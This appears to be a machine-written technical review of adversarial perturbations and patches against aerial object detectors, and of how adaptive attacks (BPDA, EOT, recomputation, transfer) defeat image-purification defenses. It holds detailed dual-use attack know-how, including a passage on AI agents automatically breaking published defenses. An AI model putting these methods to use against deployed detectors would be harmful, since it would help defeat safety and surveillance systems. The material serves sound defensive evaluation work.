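# Denoising and purification defenses for remote-sensing object detectors, and adaptive attacks on them

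## Overhead object detectors, attacks on them and defenses that clean the image

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image and assigns each one a class. Overhead detectors do this in images from satellites, aircraft and drones, mostly to find vehicles, ships, aircraft and buildings. These platforms produce far more footage than people can look through. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) expect that a detector will search the footage from military drones and pass its finds to a human operator, who confirms or rejects them. An object that the detector misses never reaches the operator, so hiding a plane from the detector may be enough to hide it from the operator too.

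Detectors are easy to mislead, at least in digital tests. An attacker can lower a detector's confidence by changing the brightness of an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, or by laying a printed pattern on a car roof. Some defenses leave the detector unchanged and clean the image first, by compressing it, smoothing it, cutting out a suspicious region or rebuilding it with another network. How well this works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the cleaning.

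### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

For every object it finds, a detector outputs a box (four numbers that fix its position and size), a class such as "ship", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors, including older versions of YOLO, also give each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A detector often proposes several boxes for the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. The user then picks a confidence threshold and discards boxes that score below it.

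Scoring a detector starts with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection counts as correct when its class is right and its IoU with a true object reaches a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, because more false alarms get through. Adhikari and colleagues found that, at a precision of 80%, a large patch on each aircraft reduced recall to zero.

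Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold by averaging precision over recall levels for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes. mAP50 accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The stricter variant from COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, averages over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95 and so penalizes slightly inaccurate boxes. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) follows each benchmark's custom and reports mAP50 for DOTA, a large collection of satellite and aerial images, and the stricter average for VisDrone, a collection of drone images, so scores on the two are not comparable.

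Papers on attacks often report an attack success ratio (ASR) instead, which is the share of objects detected before the attack that the attack hides. Definitions vary, and *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) also counts vehicles that the detector still finds but misclassifies. ASR does not count false alarms, whereas mAP also falls when an attack makes the detector report many objects that are not there. Evaluating a defended detector also requires its clean accuracy, which is the detection accuracy on unattacked images with the defense switched on.

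### Small objects in very large images

COCO calls an object small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, while DOTA's small objects measure 10 to 50 pixels, according to *Boundary and Position Information Mining for Aerial Small Object Detection* (2026). Nearly every object in AI-TOD-v2, an aerial benchmark of tiny objects, would be small by COCO's standard. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) reports that the benchmark's objects average 12.7 pixels, with 86% under 16 pixels and none above 64. Aerial images are also crowded. One AI-TOD-v2 image holds 2,667 objects, VisDrone averages about 41 per image, and some DOTA images contain up to 10,000.

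DOTA images are also several thousand pixels wide, more than a detector can usually process at once. Shrinking the image makes it fit but loses detail. On VisDrone, Becker and colleagues raised the AP of one YOLO model from 33.7 to 38.5 just by training and running it at 2,048 pixels instead of 1,280. The alternative is to cut the image into tiles and run the detector on each. Tiles normally overlap so that an object cut in two at one tile's edge appears whole in the next (*Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, 2025). However, the overlap can cause the same object to be detected twice. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the box around a fragment of an object has an IoU of only 0.41 with the full box from the neighboring tile, so non-maximum suppression keeps both boxes and the fragment counts as a false alarm. In their tests on DOTA, tiling with a better merging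 step still beat the best single pass by 4.3 to 5.6 points of mAP50 for every detector.

Small objects and large images both make it harder to defend a detector by altering the image. A smoothing filter five pixels wide spans about 40% of a 12.7-pixel car but only 2.5% of an object 200 pixels across, so results from ground-level photographs probably understate how much these defenses reduce accuracy on unattacked overhead images. The defense also has to process the whole image. A 4,000-pixel-square image cut into 1,024-pixel tiles with 30% overlap, as in the DOTA tests, produces 36 tiles, so a cleaning step that takes one second per tile takes 36 seconds per image unless the tiles are processed in parallel.

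### Perturbations

A perturbation is a small change spread over all or much of the image. The attacker fixes a budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. In an image with 256 brightness levels and ε = 8, a pixel at level 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

The standard way to spend this budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training a network uses gradients to adjust the network's weights so that a loss, a measure of its error, goes down. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up. In the form that Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, give for iterative attacks, with the limiting step written in, the update is

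$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_t$ the attacked image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every pixel moves by the same small step α. The clip operation then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, which is the "projection" in the attack's name. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and later steps can revise earlier changes. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and is usually weaker.

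For a detector, the loss $L$ has several parts. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, sums four terms, two for what a box contains and two for where it is. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has them is called white-box. When a defense processes the image before the detector, "white-box" may mean that the attacker knows only the detector or also the defense, and this difference can determine whether the attack succeeds.

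To add perturbations, an attacker also needs access to the image file after the camera has produced it. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, doubt that attackers often have such access without also being able to do more harm, since an intruder in the defender's network could do more damage than adding faint noise to images. They consider it plausible, however, that an attacker could alter images in transit between the service that collects them and the one that analyzes them.

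### Patches

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region, which an attacker can print and place on or near an object. The attacker can choose any pixel values within that region, with no limit ε, but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker optimizes the patch over many images because the same printed pattern has to work on new vehicles and backgrounds. The main aim is to lower the detector's highest objectness or confidence score. Additional loss terms favor printable colors and smooth areas of color that a camera can resolve. Randomly changing the patch's size, rotation and brightness during optimization helps it work under different viewing conditions.

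Any object laid on a car hides part of it, so a patch result means little without a control patch of the same size with a random pattern. Adhikari and colleagues ran such controls for aircraft in DOTA, Hartnett and colleagues ran them for cars photographed from the air, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran them for cars in a street seen from above. In all the tests below, the researchers pasted the patches in digitally.

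| Test | No patch | Random pattern | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues, large patch on aircraft (AP, %) | 100 | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Adhikari and colleagues, small patch on aircraft (AP, %) | 100 | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Adhikari and colleagues, large patch beside aircraft (AP, %) | 100 | 99.0 | 83.3 |
| Woo and Lee, patch on car roof (mAP, %) | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, 160-pixel patch, aerial car images (mAP, %) | 45 | 40 | 19 |
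| Hartnett and colleagues, 320-pixel patch, aerial car images (mAP, %) | 45 | 27 | 0 |

The figure for aircraft is 100% because Adhikari and colleagues used the detector's own output on unpatched images as the ground truth. Their small patch is the most impressive entry, because it covers only 1% of the aircraft's box and random noise of that size has almost no effect. Woo and Lee attribute the drop in the car-roof test mainly to the optimized pattern, but by their own figures a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost.

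### Printed patches on real vehicles

The clearest physical success comes from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector whose weights they knew, using patches optimized on images of the same street and car park where they later filmed. They printed the patches at about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, put them on the roofs of three cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony 40 meters up and from a drone at 60 meters. Averaged over the frames, the patched cars kept between 20% and 75% of their normal objectness score, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In one example, the scores of two cars in the car park fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches in the digital tests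 but worse in the physical ones.

The physical test compared results only with bare cars and had no printed random pattern as a control, so simple covering explains some unknown part of the drop. The physical figures in Woo and Lee come from Du and colleagues, so they are not a second trial.

Hartnett and colleagues got the opposite result. They fixed four-foot-square patches to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert, placed others on the ground along its route, and filmed it with a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters). They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although the same patches did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs. Their best explanation is a mismatch in scale. One patch covered 48 meters of ground on each side in the satellite images used to design it, but the printed version measured 1.2 meters, about forty times smaller. In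 a digital check, resizing the patch or the background to 89.5% canceled the attack. Varying the scale during optimization didn't help, but they varied it only by up to a factor of two in either direction.

The newest trial also gave a null result, though a weak one. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured which colors their printer could produce, optimized a decal within that range and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. They detected no transfer of the attack in 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. The success rate could still be as high as 0.133, which is above the 0.121 found in simulation, so the trial was too small to tell a working decal from a useless one.

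On balance, patch attacks are a real threat when the camera flies low, the attacker knows the detector and the patch is fitted to the scene. At greater heights or in an unfamiliar scene, the evidence from printed patches so far suggests that the attacks fail.

### Cleaning the image before detection

A purifier $g$ is any stage that alters the image $x$ before it reaches the detector $f$, in order to remove an attack. The defended system computes $f(g(x))$. On an attacked image, this output should match what the detector would have found without the attack, and on a clean image it should stay close to $f(x)$. The attacker optimizes against $f$ alone in an ordinary attack and against $f$ and $g$ together in an adaptive attack.

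Purifiers come in four families:

- Filters apply a fixed operation such as JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of color levels, or smoothing. The hope is that a faint perturbation disappears along with the fine detail.
- Patch removers look for the region that holds a patch and blank it out or inpaint it, which means filling it with plausible content inferred from the surroundings.
- Autoencoders are networks that squeeze an image into a compact code and rebuild it. As purifiers, they learn from examples to rebuild a clean image from an attacked one.
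- Diffusion models are image generators that have learned to remove noise step by step. The defender adds noise to swamp the perturbation and lets the model take it out again.

Tests with simulated motion blur give a first idea of how well a filter might work against adversarial patches. In *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection*, a standard patch on vehicles in VisDrone images had a success rate of 87.6% under the mildest blur and 42.3% under the strongest. When the patch was optimized with simulated blur, its success rate fell only from 87.9% to 61.8%. An attacker can also plan for a filter used as a defense.

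The main alternative to purifying is adversarial training, which changes the detector itself. At each training step the defender runs an attack such as PGD on the current network and then updates the weights to get the attacked images right:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ within the budget, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times the usual computation. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists other defenses that alter the model or its training, and these too require access to the network.

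People choose purifiers largely because they don't require retraining the detector, which matters to an operator who bought the detector from someone else or has already certified it. In principle, the same purifier can also serve any detector. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) present their patch defense for drones in those terms in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*. People also hope that purifiers will reduce accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training, which usually gives up some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. When objects are a dozen pixels wide, this needs to be checked for each purifier.

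Much of the testing of defenses so far has been on tasks other than detection. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare their survey with ten earlier surveys of defenses, all of which cover image classification and only one of which covers object detection. Scene classification gives a whole image one label, such as "harbor", without boxes. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Salient object detection, despite its name, also works pixel by pixel, marking whatever stands out most in the image, usually without naming it. A defense can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another because attacks differ so much in strength between them. In digital tests on simulated aerial images, Shrestha and colleagues measured the success rate of their decals against both segmentation networks and box detectors, then subtracted the success rate of a same-sized control. The net success rate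 reached 0.596 on segmentation but never exceeded 0.026 on detection.

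## How an attack takes the cleaning stage into account

An ordinary attack fits its pixel changes closely to the detector, and almost anything that alters the image afterwards disturbs them. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbors, and the perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 brightness levels from one pixel to the next. A pixel darkened by 8 sits between two brightened by 8, so after filtering it is 2.7 levels brighter than it would have been without the attack. The filter has shrunk the perturbation to a third of its size and reversed its sign. If the attacker had used stripes ten pixels wide, the filter would have changed only their edges. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose the wide stripes, so the filter's success against the alternating pattern is no evidence that it would stop this attacker.

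Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured the difference between attacks that ignore purification and attacks that account for it. They tested image classification on 500 ImageNet-type photographs, with an attack budget of 4 brightness levels. The attacker knew the classifier's weights in every test. The adaptive attack also accounted for purification, but always used a fast diffusion model in place of the purifier under test.

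| Purifier | Images misclassified, ordinary attack (%) | Images misclassified, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Averaging filter, 5 pixels wide | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure, a diffusion model | 6.0 | 63.6 |

DiffPure looks nearly safe when tested only against the ordinary attack. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, give such tests almost no weight, because many published defenses had already passed them and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

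### The gradient through purifier and detector

To attack the whole system $f(g(x))$, PGD needs to know how a small change to each raw pixel affects the loss at the far end. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $z$ is the purified image. The right-hand factor measures how the loss changes with each purified pixel, which an ordinary attack computes at the raw image instead. The Jacobian $J_g(x)$ contains the effect of every raw pixel on every purified pixel. For the three-pixel filter, it makes the gradient at each raw pixel the average of the detector's gradients at three neighboring purified pixels, which steers PGD away from alternating patterns and toward stripes. For a color tile 1,024 pixels square, the full Jacobian would have about ten trillion entries, but standard software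 multiplies by it layer by layer without ever storing the full matrix.

If the purifier $g$ is smooth, as most neural networks are for this purpose, an adaptive attacker only needs to run PGD on the purifier and the detector as one network.

Many purifiers are not smooth. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Images that fool the system still exist, but PGD fails to find them. A purifier can have this effect through steps with zero gradient, randomness, or a computation too long to differentiate in the usual way, and attackers have a way around each.

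### Steps with zero gradient

A purifier might round every 8-bit pixel value to the nearest of 8 evenly spaced levels: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. Pixels at 99, 100 and 101 all become 109. Because the output is flat almost everywhere, the gradient with respect to the raw pixel is almost always zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, which is then also zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and a careless tester would report a perfect defense.

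But an attacker can easily change the purifier's output. The purifier has seven thresholds, halfway between neighboring levels, and the lowest lies between 18 and 19. With a budget of 8, the attacker can push the values 11 to 18 up over this threshold and the values 19 to 26 down over it. That is 16 values per threshold, or 112 of the 256 possible values (about 44%) across all seven. Rounding erases the attacker's changes to the other pixels, but it changes every pixel that crosses a threshold by about 36, more than four times the budget.

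Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, recovers a usable gradient. The attacker runs the real purifier forward, but when computing the gradient replaces it with a smooth stand-in that behaves similarly. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It amounts to deleting the Jacobian from the formula above:

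$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker purifies the image, computes which way each purified pixel should move, and moves the raw pixel that way. This treats purification as the identity, so that any change to a raw pixel changes the purified pixel by the same amount. When purification rounds pixel values, this is wrong for a single pixel at nearly every step. For example, a raw value of 50 is rounded to 36. Raising it to 52 and then 54 leaves the output at 36, but raising it to 56 changes the output to 73. Averaged over many pixels, the approximation is about right. If the attacker raises all 256 possible values by 8, 56 of them cross a rounding threshold and their outputs rise by about 36, which is an average change of about 8 across all 256.

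The attack must run the real purifier on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack became far weaker or failed. BPDA also needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is only roughly correct. Athalye and colleagues used the identity as the stand-in against reduced color depth and JPEG compression on ImageNet photographs, and combined BPDA with averaging when the transformations were also random. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defense in that group.

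The identity works only if the purifier leaves an image nearly unchanged. Wang and colleagues attacked the same substitute diffusion model once with the identity and once with its true gradient. Against the averaging filter, the resulting images succeeded 77.6% of the time with the identity and 94.2% with the true gradient. Against DiffPure, the rates were 15.8% and 63.6%. They attribute this to diffusion models substantially changing even clean images, which makes the identity a poor approximation. A test that relies on it can therefore make a diffusion purifier look much stronger than it is. Testers use it anyway because exact gradients through a diffusion model take a lot of time and memory, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025).

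### Randomness

Some purifiers draw random numbers each time they run, for example to add noise or to choose which pixels to replace. A gradient from one run then shows how to beat that run, and the next run differs. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over several draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y\big)$$

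Averaging the gradient over many draws tends to cancel the parts that depend on a particular draw, leaving a direction that works for most of them. Makers of printed patches average over viewing conditions in the same way.

One defense that Athalye and colleagues examined resizes each photograph to a random size and pads it at random before classification. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 8 levels, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Against another random defense, EOT succeeded with ten random draws per step.

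Randomness also affects scoring. If a tester makes many candidate images and keeps those that fooled the purifier once, some will have succeeded by luck. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that too few repetitions distort the success rate. *PurSAMERE* (2026) includes a test that removes the uncertainty by giving the attacker the purifier's random seed as well as the weights of both networks, so the attacker can predict the purifier's output.

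### Long computations

Some purifiers run a network dozens or hundreds of times, feeding each output into the next run. To compute a gradient, software normally stores the intermediate results of every layer in every run, so computing it through 100 runs takes about 100 times the memory needed for one. The gradient can also shrink toward zero or grow without limit as it passes back through so many layers.

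Recomputation, also known as checkpointing, solves the memory problem. The attacker stores only the image that enters each run and discards the network's internal results. When the backward calculation reaches a run, the software repeats it from the stored image, computes its gradient and discards the internal results again. This adds roughly one extra forward pass, and the gradient is exact. The MEFA framework uses recomputation to keep memory use constant however many purification steps there are, which makes EOT with exact gradients feasible even for diffusion models.

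When the gradient vanishes or explodes, having enough memory to compute it does not help. Athalye and colleagues instead search over a different set of variables, from which they can generate images that the purifier should leave unchanged. This avoids differentiating through the long loop. They also reject slowness as a defense, since a system that takes ten seconds per image to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

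### Attacks that need no gradient from the purifier

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes images against one system and then uses them against another. The attacker can train a copy of the purifier, or use a public one, and optimize through that. Wang and colleagues got their adaptive results this way, so keeping the purifier secret offered little protection in their tests. Success depended heavily on the substitute. Images optimized through a substitute diffusion model fooled DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for images optimized through an averaging filter. The attacker always had the right classifier, so these results don't show what happens when the attacker has to guess both stages.

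In a query attack, the attacker submits slightly different images and observes how the system's scores, or just its decisions, change. When the cleaning stage rounds pixel values, these queries reveal effects that the gradient misses, because two images several brightness levels apart can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. An outsider may never get to query a military detector thousands of times, but the people testing a defense can. They should do so because the result shows whether their gradient attack was effective.

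An attacker with full knowledge should always do at least as well as one with less. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that something has gone wrong with a gradient attack:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A transfer or query attack works better than the gradient attack.
- Random search finds images that fool the system where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.
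- An unlimited budget does not bring the success rate to 100%.

Thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off values, showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, against its designers' white-box attack, which used the weights of the whole system. Adversarial images made against another model lowered accuracy to 67%, but a white-box attack that worked properly should have lowered it at least as far. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

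### How the early learned denoisers failed

Researchers proposed several learned purifiers in 2017 and early 2018, all for image classification. The table compares the accuracy each kept in its designers' tests with the accuracy it kept when others attacked it. For MagNet and Defense-GAN, the attack sizes differ between the two columns.

| Purifier | Images | Designers' test (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
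|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN, strongest version | MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 95 | 55 |
| High-level representation guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75 | 0 |

MagNet rejects images that look too unlike normal ones, then passes the rest through an autoencoder. Meng and Chen (2017), who introduced it, found that accuracy dropped to 0% when the attacker knew the weights of both the autoencoder and the classifier. They argued that no defense was likely to withstand such an attacker, and proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random, so that the choice acts like a secret key. Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not which autoencoder was chosen, accuracy rose to 80%.

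In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then trained 32 autoencoders of their own and optimized each image to fool all of them. Those images fooled the defender's separately trained autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The comparison with ciphers fails because autoencoders that learn from similar images have similar weaknesses, whereas a wrong key gives no information about the right one. MagNet still made the attack somewhat harder, requiring an average perturbation 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

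Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier that learns to turn attacked images back into clean ones, simply by including the purifier in the attack's loss. Like rounding, APE-GAN magnified the perturbation. Its reconstructions were an average distance of 5.8 from the original images, compared with 4.3 for the attacked images.

Defense-GAN resisted attack best, though only on handwritten digits. It searches for the image closest to the input among those that a trained generator can produce, and classifies that image instead. Its designers differentiated through the whole search and fooled the classifier on at most 30% of images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. This low success rate is one of the warning signs above. Athalye and colleagues found images that fool the classifier among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would return these images unchanged,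 so the defense fails in principle, but the real search is imperfect and changed them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

The guided denoiser is the clearest example of a purifier that held up against ordinary attacks but failed when the attack took it into account. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to clean images so that the classifier's output matched its output on the clean originals. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. Under attack it was 75.2% at a budget of 4 levels and 69.2% at 16, compared with about 14% without the denoiser. A related version won first place among 107 teams in a public competition. Liao, Liang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks ignored the denoiser.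 Four months later, Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of 4 levels, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier choose any class. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT because the denoiser was smooth and not random.

Liao and colleagues' experiments also show that a purified image can closely resemble the original and still fool a classifier. A simpler denoiser that they trained to restore pixel values left a smaller error than a standard autoencoder did (0.014 compared with 0.036 at a perturbation budget of 4), but the classifier was only 20.0% accurate on its output, compared with 51.4% on the autoencoder's. The classifier amplified the small perturbation that remained. Measuring how closely a purified image resembles the original therefore can't replace measuring detection accuracy.

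### From incomplete tests to current practice

Athalye and colleagues' wider survey covered nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held.

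Researchers responded by testing their own defenses adaptively, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defenses with some adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had included an adaptive test, and defeated every one. All the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

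The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques and were simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the complete system, including any preprocessing, and choosing a loss for which a higher value always means a more successful attack. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own.

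That conclusion is at least partly out of date. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published defenses and asked them to write the attacks. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. In the later conference version, several agents together broke 37%. These were models from 2025 or earlier, so the share is probably higher now. *Claudini* (2026), which used AI agents to discover better attacks on language models, proposes that every new defense should at least survive such an automated search. The same standard would make sense for purifiers, because a break is easy to verify by running the detector.

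The MEFA framework gives the most useful recent guidance on testing purifiers. The test should cover the whole random, repeated cleaning process and the model behind it, using exact gradients and enough random draws. Running a standard attack package is not enough. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and one in which PGD with EOT tested them better.

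The best recent example of these checks comes from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), on purifiers that clean images of web pages for AI agents. The pages are large, so the purifiers work in tiles, as they would on satellite images. The attack uses exact gradients through the denoiser and the blending of tiles, averages over noise draws, and needs BPDA only for JPEG compression. The checks showed that the attack had limits. Running it for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points with one purifier and 15 points with the other, so it had not converged against the second. At a perturbation budget of 128 out of 255, tested on 10 pages, accuracy was still 30% and 35% with the two purifiers. With a budget that large, an attacker can turn any page uniform gray, so a better attack must exist unless the agent could score that well by guessing.

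Adversarial training remains the main defense that withstands adaptive tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to types of attack not used in training.

### What changes when the target is a detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector considers thousands of candidate boxes, and an overhead image often has dozens of objects to hide. An attack that maximizes the detector's training loss can lower mAP a lot without hiding any of them, because the loss also rises when boxes move. On a car 12.7 pixels wide, shifting the box sideways by just over four pixels brings the IoU below 0.5. mAP50 then counts a missed car and a false alarm, although an operator would still see a box on the car.

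To hide an object, the attacker has to lower the confidence of every candidate box that overlaps it, because if only the strongest box is removed, the detector can report the next strongest. Non-maximum suppression has no useful gradient, but the attacker can push all the raw scores that enter it below the threshold, so that no box is left to select. With a tiled image, pixels in the overlap between two tiles pass through the purifier and detector twice, so the attacker must add the gradients from both tiles. Otherwise, an attack that hides a ship in one tile may leave it detectable in the next.

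Purifiers that locate patches add a hard decision. In simplified form,

$$g(x) = (1 - m(x)) \odot x + m(x) \odot c$$

where the mask $m(x)$ is 1 at pixels that a locating network scores above some threshold and 0 elsewhere, $c$ is the replacement content, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Once the mask covers the patch, the patch's pixels no longer reach the detector. The mask is also flat except exactly at the threshold, as in the rounding example. The gradient at the patch is therefore zero, and an attacker who follows it learns nothing about how to escape the mask.

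The attacker can use BPDA here too, keeping the hard mask in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, which then shows how to lower the locator's score. The patch has to keep that score low while still causing the detector to fail. These aims may conflict, which is the best reason to hope that some patch removers are robust. On ground-level images, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one locator and barely affected another, and that defenses with complex or random models held up relatively well. But complexity and randomness often cause obfuscated gradients, so those results need the checks above before they count as evidence of robustness.

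### Questions for any claimed defense

- Did the attacker optimize against the purifier and the detector together, and which weights, settings and random choices did the attacker know?
- How did the gradient pass through the purifier: exactly, through a stand-in, or not at all? If the stand-in was the identity, does the purifier really leave clean images almost unchanged?
- If the purifier is random, how many draws did the attacker average at each step, and did the testers score the finished images on new draws?
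- Did they continue the attack until more steps made no difference, and did a very large budget or patch bring detection close to zero?
- Did a transfer or query attack do better than the gradient attack?
- Did the loss match the harm, such as hidden vehicles or false alarms, and for a patch remover, did the attack also try to escape the mask?
- Did the testers use a detector on overhead images, or a different task or image type?
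- How much clean accuracy and running time does the purifier cost on those images?

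## Compression, reduced color depth and smoothing

The purifiers that need the least computation are ordinary image operations that require no training, such as JPEG compression or smoothing out isolated specks. Researchers have tested them mostly on image classifiers and ground-level photographs, and the results below come from such tests unless stated otherwise.

### Fewer colors and median smoothing

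An image format can represent far more distinct images than a classifier needs to tell apart. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed operations called squeezers, which turn many similar images into one, leaving the attacker fewer to choose from.

One squeezer reduces the color depth. To keep $i$ bits per color channel, it scales each pixel value $x$ to between 0 and 1 and computes

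$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

Reducing color depth to four bits leaves 16 brightness levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Five bits leave 32 levels, about 8 apart.

Another squeezer, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. A lone white pixel in a dark area disappears because it is never the middle value, while a straight edge between two areas stays sharp. Averaging would blur both. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that median filtering also worked better than averaging against attacks. A slower method, non-local means, searches a larger area for small patches that resemble the one around each pixel and averages them, which cancels random noise.

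Xu and colleagues tested these squeezers on ImageNet photographs against nine ordinary attacks, including the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random starting point.

| Squeezer | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack, average of nine (%) | Accuracy under BIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5-bit color | 69.4 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 4-bit color | 68.0 | 52.1 | 4 |
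| Median, 2 × 2 window | 65.4 | 68.1 | 28 |
| Median, 3 × 3 window | 62.1 | 67.2 | 41 |
| Non-local means | 65.4 | 57.1 | 25 |

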